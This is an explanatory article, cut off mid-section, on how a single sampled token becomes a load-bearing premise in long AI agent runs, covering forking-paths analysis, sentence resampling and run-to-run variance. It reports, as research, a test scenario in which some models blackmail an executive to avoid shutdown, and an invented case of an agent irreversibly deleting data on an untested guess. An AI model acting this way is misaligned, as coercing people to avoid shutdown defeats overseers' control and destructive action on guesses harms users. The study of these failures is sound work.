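# How a single sampled token becomes a premise that a long AI agent run depends on

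## How does a sampled token become a premise?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by a random draw weighted toward likelier tokens. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or searching a database, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Whatever the model has produced so far becomes part of what it reads next. A word drawn at random early on can therefore serve as a fact later, and a long series of actions can depend on it.

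### From scores to a token

Context is the term for all the text a model reads when it produces the next token, or, as the AI company Anthropic puts it in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the set of tokens that goes in when one samples from the model. Given a context, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

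pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token takes most of the probability. A high temperature narrows them.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, works this through for a customer-support agent with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below adds each row's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and with four tokens it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all four are equally likely.

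| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

To sample, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. At temperature 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64% of draws and does something else in the rest. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so implementations usually take the highest-scoring token every time instead. Even then, a deployed agent can behave differently from run to run because databases change. Hydari and Iqbal explain that other users' requests on the same server can also shift the scores very slightly, which is enough to change which token scores highest when two are nearly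 tied.

Whatever method the software uses to pick the token, it appends the token to the context without the probabilities that produced it. The model then scores the vocabulary again.

### The loop around the model

An agent runs a second loop around this one. Software called the harness runs the outer loop, building the context, executing tools and storing state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. As a side effect, the model's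 earlier statements stay in the prompt word for word until the context grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to end, and a trajectory is the full record of its text, actions and results. *Divergent Paths* (2026) treats a run as a single realisation of a random process in which, on many tasks, identical starting conditions lead to success in some runs and failure in others.

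A sampled token matters more in an agent than in a chat because of the outer loop. In a chat, a different token often changes only the phrasing, but an agent's harness parses the output into an action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that might filter a table for customers whose status is "active", or for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers, so all of the agent's later steps start from a different result.

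### Two buckets

In an invented example, a company keeps files in two cloud storage buckets, bucket-a and bucket-b. One is the staging bucket, which holds test data, and the other holds live customer data. A user tells an agent to clear the staging bucket, but nothing in the agent's context shows which bucket that is.

The model is writing a sentence that names the staging bucket. It gives "bucket-a" a probability of 0.6 and "bucket-b" 0.4. (A real tokenizer would probably split these names, so the choice would happen at the first token that differs.) The entropy of this choice is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The sampler picks "bucket-a", and the context now contains the sentence "The staging bucket is bucket-a."

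Next the model has to write the command that deletes the files. Before the sentence existed, the chance that this command would target bucket-a was about 0.6. Now the context contains an instruction to clear the staging bucket and a statement that bucket-a is the staging bucket, so the probability rises to, say, 0.99. The entropy at that point is 0.08 bits, so anyone who inspected only the delete command would find almost no uncertainty in it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about question answering. Once a model has written that the current year is 2021, it names the wrong British head of state with near certainty.

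The 0.6 appears nowhere in the text. Running the model again on the same words up to the same point could recover it, but the loop has no step that does so. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a handoff keeps a result but omits its uncertainty, and later steps may then treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise. The paper adds that passing on only a score would restore just part of what was lost. A note reading "confidence 0.6" leaves out the alternative, bucket-b, and what evidence would decide between the two.

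The tool then reports that it has deleted 4,312 objects from bucket-a, and the harness appends this as well. The report is accurate, but it provides no evidence about which bucket was staging. The context now names bucket-a three times but contains no test of the guess. If the guess was wrong, the customer data may be permanently lost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a sequence that ends this way, in which a false assumption stays in memory until an action turns it into a change that no checkpoint can undo.

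Lowering the temperature would have made the guess more repeatable but no better informed. At 0.5, the same scores give bucket-a a probability of 0.69, and at 0 the model always picks it. If bucket-b is the staging bucket, the agent deletes the wrong data in every run at temperature 0, instead of in six runs out of ten.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues against inferring that the agent had already settled on bucket-a before it wrote the sentence. When two runs first differ at the random draw, the difference is no evidence that the model held different hidden choices beforehand. If the model later explains its choice, it may have composed that rationale after the choice was in the text.

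However, a choice can't always be traced to a single sampled token, because current agents often reason at length before they act and can settle on an action gradually over many sentences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the action a model favoured switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. Even when the action it eventually took already had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one more switch.

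### Wording, guesses and premises

Most random draws in a run are harmless, and it helps to have separate names for what a draw can do.

Some tokens change only the wording. If the agent had written "So the staging bucket is bucket-a", nothing after it would need to differ. These tokens can have high entropy, since there are many ways to start a sentence. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds that high-entropy tokens are frequently connectors such as "since", "therefore" and "thus", while word suffixes and pieces of code tend to have low entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) gives the high-entropy minority a larger role, as forks that lead a model's reasoning down different paths. Each description can fit some tokens, but forks seem to be rarer. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to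 plan the solution, and most only varied the phrasing. High entropy shows that the model could easily have sampled a different token, but not whether that would have changed anything later in the run.

A token can also be a guess, as "bucket-a" is. Replacing it with a different guess changes the text's claim, but that change may have no consequences, for example if the user cancels the task a moment later.

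A guess becomes a premise when the agent treats it as true in later steps. The agent does this with the sentence about bucket-a when it issues the delete command. If it had first read the labels on both buckets, the same sentence would have remained a hypothesis to test. So we can't tell from a token or its probability whether it will become a premise, because that depends on what the agent does next.

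A premise is load-bearing if replacing it with a plausible alternative would substantially change the distribution of outcomes. The adjective comes from strategic planning. *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar et al., 1993), a RAND study for the US Army, set out a method for planning under great uncertainty and counted an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar's later book of the same title focuses on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

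### Testing whether a premise is load-bearing

If an agent's environment can be restored, researchers can test how much a run depends on a premise. They keep the trajectory up to the premise, have the agent continue many times with the premise and many times with the alternative, and compare how the runs end. In the bucket example (the numbers are again invented), 97 of 100 continuations might empty bucket-a after the original sentence, and 2 of 100 after "The staging bucket is bucket-b." The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the premise. If the only change were "Therefore" in place of "So", the two counts would differ only by chance.

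*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to sentences in mathematical reasoning. It generates 100 continuations that keep a sentence and 100 in which the model rewrites it, excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original, and measures how much the two distributions of final answers differ. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies the test to actions. It restores the environment to the moment before a step, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It then subtracts the success rate of five continuations that repeat the original action from the success rate with the substitute, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try regardless of what is changed.

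The replacement should be a sentence the model could plausibly have written at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that such sentences had much larger effects on a model's decisions than sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts, whose effects were close to zero. Deleting a sentence is also unreliable, because the model may write the same idea again. If the line about bucket-a is deleted, the agent still has to name a bucket, and six times out of ten it would soon name bucket-a again. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the content no longer returns, and count the attempts.

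Whether a premise is load-bearing also depends on the agent's environment. Suppose the delete tool refuses any bucket without a staging label. An agent that starts with the wrong bucket gets an error message and tries the other, so the run ends the same way whichever bucket the sentence named. The guess was just as uncertain, and the later steps relied on it just as much, but the outcome no longer depends on it.

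All this is a reason to focus on the claim or the action rather than the token, even though a single sampled token can determine which claim the agent makes or which action it takes. The agent could have made the same guess with entirely different tokens, such as "staging must be the first one". Bogdan and colleagues prefer to analyze sentences for similar reasons, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph may mix several. For effects outside the text, the action is the natural unit because the storage service receives only the command.

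### Acting on a guess

By definition, a load-bearing premise can be true. If bucket-a really is the staging bucket, the sentence is correct, the task succeeds, and the trajectory looks exactly like that of an agent that knew. Agents also have to commit to premises, because every command needs a definite target, and an agent that never chose between the buckets would clear neither. *EvoBelief* (2026) offers a workable rule for agents that learn about their environment: an untested hypothesis may motivate an experiment, but it cannot justify an action as if it were established knowledge. Under that rule, the guess about bucket-a is enough reason to look inside the bucket but not to empty it.

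*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a standard for acting on a user's behalf. An agent may act if, for each claim behind the action, its observations show the claim to be true, the user has resolved the question when asked, or the agent discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. In a test similar to the bucket problem, a user asks an agent to cancel "the" reservation under a name that matches two reservations, and cancellation is irreversible. When the search displayed one reservation and stated that two matched, 36 earlier models went ahead with a cancellation in 54% of runs on average. When it displayed both, they did so in 20%. Three of the newest models in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either case.

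Those same three models went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. The tool's description gave them no reason to doubt that the list was complete, so it would be harsh to call this a guess. Zhao and colleagues regard this condition as a test of the interface more than of the agent. The premise that only one reservation fitted was still false, but it entered the run through a tool result rather than an uncertain draw.

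## Can one token decide the outcome?

The test for a load-bearing premise also works on a single token. Researchers can replace the token with another that the model might have sampled and see how often the ending changes. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues turned this into a systematic method called Forking Paths Analysis, which they used to look for forking tokens. Replacing a forking token with another probable token leads to very different outcomes.

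### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues first have the model write one complete answer to a question, called the base path, by choosing the most likely token at every position. At each position t, they list up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each candidate w, they keep the text before t, put w at position t, and have the model write 30 new continuations. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

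This gives two kinds of distribution. The first, oₜ(w), holds the share of continuations that end in each answer when token w stands at position t. The second averages over the candidates, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · oₜ(w)

So oₜ describes how the answer would turn out if the model resumed from position t and drew the next token itself. (The 2024 paper also weights each continuation by its own probability.)

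In the two-bucket example, the agent writes "bucket-a" with probability 0.6 and "bucket-b" with probability 0.4. It empties bucket-a in 97% of runs where it writes "bucket-a" and 2% of runs where it writes "bucket-b". Before it writes either name, the chance that it will empty bucket-a is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.59. Once it writes "bucket-a", the chance is 0.97. A fork appears as a jump like this in the curve of oₜ.

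To find jumps without judging each plot by eye, Bigelow and colleagues reduce oₜ to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fit the resulting curve with straight segments, using a statistical model that estimates the number and positions of the breaks, called change points.

A second measure looks at the tokens the base path passed over. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of tokens that would have moved the distribution of answers a long way from the base path's. With the threshold behind the figures below, and only two possible answers, that means a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. Survival is the chance of sampling all the way to position t without picking any such token:

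S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

This is the standard definition. The paper instead prints 1 minus the product of the hazards, which would rise toward 1 as the text gets longer. Its plotted curves fall, as the standard definition requires, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Under the standard definition, even a 1% hazard per token reduces survival to 22% after 150 tokens.

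Bigelow and colleagues applied both measures to about 30 texts in each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Maths word problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
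| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that chain several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old and did not reason at length before answering, so these rates are out of date. They are also imprecise, because with 30 texts per task, a measured 30% is compatible with anything from about 17% to 48%. The results still establish that forking tokens exist in ordinary question answering, though most texts had none. Where the method found no change point, the model usually favored one answer strongly from start to finish.

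Because oₜ is the weighted average of the oₜ(w), it must shift once the base path passes a probable alternative that would have changed the answer, as in the bucket example. Most CoinFlip curves are flat, so such alternatives should be rare, yet mean survival there is only 0.20. Part of that hazard is therefore probably noise from estimating each distribution with 30 continuations. Bigelow and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures and concluded that they identify different forks, but noise in the survival figures would also explain the lack of correlation.

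### Mia or Robin

The clearest case is a HotpotQA question that depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, and for the first 33 tokens of the base path, she is the most common answer among the continuations. At token 34, the model has to name the actress. It writes "Mia", and the distribution of answers collapses onto Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. If token 34 is "Robin" instead, the distribution of answers is quite different.

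The model then writes that Mia Sara appeared in the film the question is about, which is also false. The first name is now a premise, and this second error keeps the text consistent with it. At the end, the model's confidence in its answer is nearly 100%, but when the whole answer is resampled from the beginning, the most common answer appears only about 40% of the time.

The base path is greedy, so random sampling did not cause this error, and GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 would repeat it every time. The most frequent answer across sampled texts is the right one, so the most likely next token can lead to an answer that isn't the most likely.

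It makes sense that the fork falls on a first name, because once "Mia" is in the text, "Sara" follows almost automatically. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured the entropy at each token as Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, answered trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the answer's first token and dropped sharply afterward. The first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

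Other forks are harder to anticipate. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 had just written an equation that correctly works out to 8.9. It then gave the digit 9 a 54% probability and the digit 8 a 29% probability, wrote "9.8", and kept that answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the leading answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by", even though the bracket only introduced an inessential detail. Across the dataset, a token's probability had almost no relation to whether it was a change point, and many of the clearest forks were tokens to which the model gave a high probability.

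### Separating forks from noise

If a bracket can change an answer, perhaps every token changes the outcome a little. The curves in the 2024 paper seem to fit this, since they jitter from token to token. To find out how much of the jitter was real, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples in *Forking Fast*. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. At each position they drew 200 continuations per candidate token, or 1,000 for two questions.

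With that many samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, apart from sharp jumps at a few forks. Estimates from separate batches differed by about as much as random draws from one fixed distribution should, and the difference shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so most of the jitter was sampling noise. For example, if the true rate of right answers is 50% at two adjacent tokens, 20 continuations from each will give rates at least 20 percentage points apart, such as 40% and 60%, about one time in four.

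The forks still appeared after the extra sampling, but many were modest. In the paper's analysis of forks, 35 questions had a jump of more than 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 had a jump of more than 0.20. A jump of 0.20 moves 20 percentage points of probability to other answers, a much smaller change than Mia Sara replacing Robin Tunney. The experiment also covers only short texts, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for the first model and 1,536 for the second.

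Resampling also filters out tokens that entropy wrongly marks as forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows an example in which entropy-based methods mark a fork where the model was only choosing between "company" and "company's".

### Reasoning models

GPT-3.5 committed to an answer within about a paragraph. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering and often recheck their steps, so there are many more points where one token can change the course of their reasoning, and also more chances to recover from a mistake.

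An informal experiment resampled a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, one token at a time. In an anatomy question, the share of correct answers rose from about 30% to about 80% once the model had written that something lay "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The model had sampled "anterior" at a probability of only 14%. In another question, the success rate rose from around 30% to between 80% and 100% after the model named option H, before it had done much reasoning about it. Each rate is based on 20 continuations, so the true rate behind a measured 80% could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The jumps persisted over many later tokens, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the examples were hand-picked and don't show how common such tokens are.

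Bogdan and colleagues studied sentences rather than single tokens, which takes less computation for texts this long. They analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten competition-style mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back, had more effect on the final answer than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations, although calculations were the largest category at about a third of all sentences.

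One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. It then computes 419,430, derives 19 bits, identifies the conflict with its earlier 20, checks the arithmetic and finally explains the leading zero.

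Sentence 13 contains no answer, so its importance doesn't show up in a cruder test that stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations look most important in that test because they produce the number, but a calculation may follow almost inevitably from a plan made much earlier. Letting the model continue normally shows how much the plan contributed. Similarly, an agent's decision to look in a certain log file can matter more than anything it then writes about the contents.

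Bogdan and colleagues studied only problems on which the model was inconsistent, and only the part of each solution before the answer became nearly certain, so their results show which sentences matter when the outcome is open but are weak evidence of how often that happens. They also acknowledge that several sentences may each be enough to produce an answer, in which case replacing any one of them changes nothing.

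### Resampled sentences and handwritten ones

A researcher could write the alternative instead of having the model generate it. Many earlier experiments did this, for example by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have, as with a handwritten sentence or one copied from another context.

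Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy insertions in a test scenario where a model runs a company's email. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models respond by blackmailing him. They inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning. To create the on-policy insertions, they had the model generate many possible next sentences from the same preceding text and kept those with the intended meaning. Some of these eliminated blackmail, whereas the off-policy insertions had little effect.

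They also examined the text immediately around each insertion and ran a parallel test on math problems. The table gives the share of insertions that did not affect the line of reasoning.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
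| Different model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

In one blackmail example, the model had just noted that only the executive could start the shutdown. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model then quoted an email about his keycard without addressing the doubt. In slides on the work, Macar and colleagues attribute such cases to error correction, saying the model ignores or overwrites a step that reads as "not me" or "not relevant". A handwritten edit can therefore have no effect even at a step that influences the outcome.

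The experiments don't separate those two explanations. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds directly to the sentence before it, while "But I'm not sure" could be about anything. Greater relevance might explain much of the difference, without any recognition of foreign text. The mathematics results also show the opposite pattern, with handwritten sentences ignored least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. This seems plausible, since a correction like "that sum is wrong" can follow any sum.

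Handwritten edits can also exaggerate a token's effect. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' reasoning at fixed steps and let the same model continue. Changes of style alone could impair the model's recovery, so an answer may change after an edit because of the unfamiliar style rather than the edited claim. For a guess like "bucket-a", swapping in "bucket-b" avoids this problem, because the model itself gave "bucket-b" a probability of 0.4, which makes the swap on-policy.

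### Influence without a pivot

A search for forks can only find influences that are concentrated in one place. Macar and colleagues looked for influences spread across a text, using multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they found a text in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

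They then cut each text off after its first sentence, its second, and so on, moved each fragment to a prompt with no hint, and had the model continue it 100 times. The longer the fragment, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence that flipped the answer. Hinted texts also used the word "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the effect came from the model reconsidering less. Replacing any one sentence in such a text would change little, even though the sentences together biased the answer.

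In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decided whether to interview applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. Even the most influential kinds of sentence in its reasoning changed the rate of invitations by only a few percentage points. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points, and "But the question is whether to interview" raised it by 4.9. Yet differences in which sentences appeared accounted, on average, for 77.5% of the gap in invitation rates between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men. That figure is less certain than the resampling results because it comes from a regression, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

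An agent can drift in the same way. It might read ten files, describe each a little more favourably than the evidence supports, and conclude that a module is safe to delete. Resampling any one description would barely affect the decision, so a search for a single token that caused the error would find none.

### Had the model already settled on an answer?

Bigelow and colleagues consider the possibility that when one token changes the answer, the model had no answer before it drew that token. They note that a person who says "hole" when they meant "hotel" doesn't usually change the story to fit, but a language model might. One possible interpretation, they write, is that people plan what they will say to some degree, while language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly".

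Whether an outcome was still open before a token was sampled depends on the distribution of outcomes at that point, not on how much the answer changes when the token is exchanged. Suppose a model would give answer A in 95% of continuations, and one token with a probability of 5% leads to B. Switching to that token changes the answer completely, even though the outcome was nearly settled before the draw.

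When the outcome was still open, the model may not have favoured any answer. Or its internal state may have favoured one answer, but the sampler drew a token belonging to another and the model continued from that text. Resampling can't distinguish these cases, because it only records what the model writes next.

Some tokens reflect an answer the model has already represented. *What's the plan?* (2026) altered models' internal activations to push them toward answering a question with a particular noun. When the noun began with a consonant, all 23 models became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before it. If a researcher then swapped the article, the answer might well change, and the article would seem to have decided the answer, even though the planned noun had already influenced the choice of article.

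For longer reasoning, whether one token can decide the outcome seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answer from partial reasoning, and compared them with a separate language model that was given only the text. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probes predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with high accuracy almost from the beginning, long before the text-only model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started out much less accurate and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Their accuracy roughly tracked the text-only model's for DeepSeek-R1, and did so less closely for GPT-OSS.

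So a model can write text that sounds undecided when its answer is already predictable, and this happens most on easy questions. Forks should be rare on those questions, because few tokens can change an answer that is predictable from the start. On hard questions, more of the outcome is still open while the model writes, so a fork is more likely to mean that the model is unsettled.

Steering experiments on four problems in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provide similar evidence about the forks themselves. The researchers added a vector to Llama-3.2 3B's activations at different points in a text to steer it toward a chosen answer. In a problem about the sale price of a book, steering toward the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss" and steering success fell almost to zero. Across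 positions, steering worked better where the target answer was still more probable, with a correlation of 0.57. These results are consistent with the model committing to an answer at the fork, but they could also occur if the word "loss" in the text outweighed the vector.

In a second test, on ten problems, Zur and colleagues predicted the whole distribution of outcomes from activations. The error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with those of a different model reading the same text. This suggests that Llama's activations carry some information, beyond what is in the text, about the paths it might still take. But *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that such a signal has several possible sources. The model may have worked out the alternatives, or it may only encode facts about the problem from which the probe learned to reconstruct the alternatives.

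A model's uncertainty may also arise earlier than the token where it becomes visible. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), replacing the activations at the digits of a stated confidence score had almost no effect, which is consistent with the model having assembled the score over earlier tokens. The same may be true of token 34. Swapping "Mia" for "Robin" showed that the final answer depended on that name, but GPT-3.5's preference for "Mia" came from its weights and the 33 tokens before it.

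## How much do runs of the same agent differ?

A single token can redirect a text, but this would matter little if an agent's runs nearly always ended the same way. The simplest way to check is to give the agent the same task many times and count its successes.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents repeatedly on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent edits the code of an open-source project to resolve a real issue report, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. The researchers paired each of three models with each of two harnesses. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. The nano-agent harness is a minimal one that the researchers built themselves, while R2E-Gym has more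 features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. Each pair attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

The table gives the mean score over ten passes through the benchmark, with the standard deviation between passes.

| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
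|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the worst and best of ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% at its suggested temperature. A developer who tests a new version once and sees a 3-point gain may therefore not have improved the agent at all. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% probability takes about nine passes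 per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36.

Noise of a few points is small compared with the almost 30 points by which changing the harness moved Devstral-2's score. But these scores are averages over 500 tasks, so they are a poor guide to whether an agent would solve a particular task again.

### At least once, or every time

Two measures get closer to that question. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and solves task i in cᵢ of those attempts, the estimates are

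pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible set of k runs out of the m that took place. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the task adds 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, to the sum for pass@5. No set of five can contain five successes, so it adds 0 to the sum for pass^5. With k = 1, both measures are simply the average success rate.

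At temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five. A set of five runs would therefore include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the strongest pair, the corresponding figures at its suggested temperature were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, so five runs would give mixed results on 27.1% of tasks.

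Chance affects the outcome on some benchmark tasks more than on others. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs and 0.5% of them in all five. Both measured values are far from these, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Its results vary between runs mainly on the remaining tasks.

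Bjarnason and colleagues also give a figure of 24.9 points, but they describe it in two ways. In the introduction, it is the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. In the results section, it is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Only the second description can be right, because DeepSWE-preview's gap between best case (pass@5) and worst case (pass^5) is 37.4 points.

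### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories for the same task and noted the first position where their tokens differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 of the model's output at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The first difference typically fell within the first 1% of the trajectory.

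Such early differences aren't surprising. If two runs have about a 13% chance of differing at each token, their median first difference will be at token 5, and at temperature 1 a choice between "Okay" and "First" is enough to make them differ. Most of these differences change only the wording. The medians measure how soon two runs stop being identical, which can be long before anything separates a success from a failure. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that early differences cascade, so longer runs should vary more. That may well be true, but these measurements can't establish it, because runs that end the same way also diverge in their wording.

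Their main example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator so that a program could loop over its pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

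The first run then assumed that the class was in a file called paginator.py and searched only that file. The second searched the whole directory containing it. Both found the right code, but the first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The second looked more carefully at how the code was organized, found the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference in phrasing that cascaded into opposite outcomes. This is plausible, since a broader search could have shown the second run more of the surrounding code. But with only one run on each side of token 94, we can't tell whether the token changed the chance of success. If Qwen3-32B solved this task half the time whichever phrase it wrote, two runs would end differently in half of all cases, and every such pair would have a first token where the two runs differed.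 The first run's guess about the file was also correct, so its failure came from a later mistake that it might have made after the other phrase too.

Resampling many times from each phrase, as in Forking Paths Analysis, would show whether the token mattered. If the true success rates were 30% and 70%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take roughly two dozen continuations from each phrase. A smaller difference would take many more.

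### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

The two Django runs diverged even though both used temperature 0, which should have made them identical. They differed because of how computers round numbers and how servers group requests.

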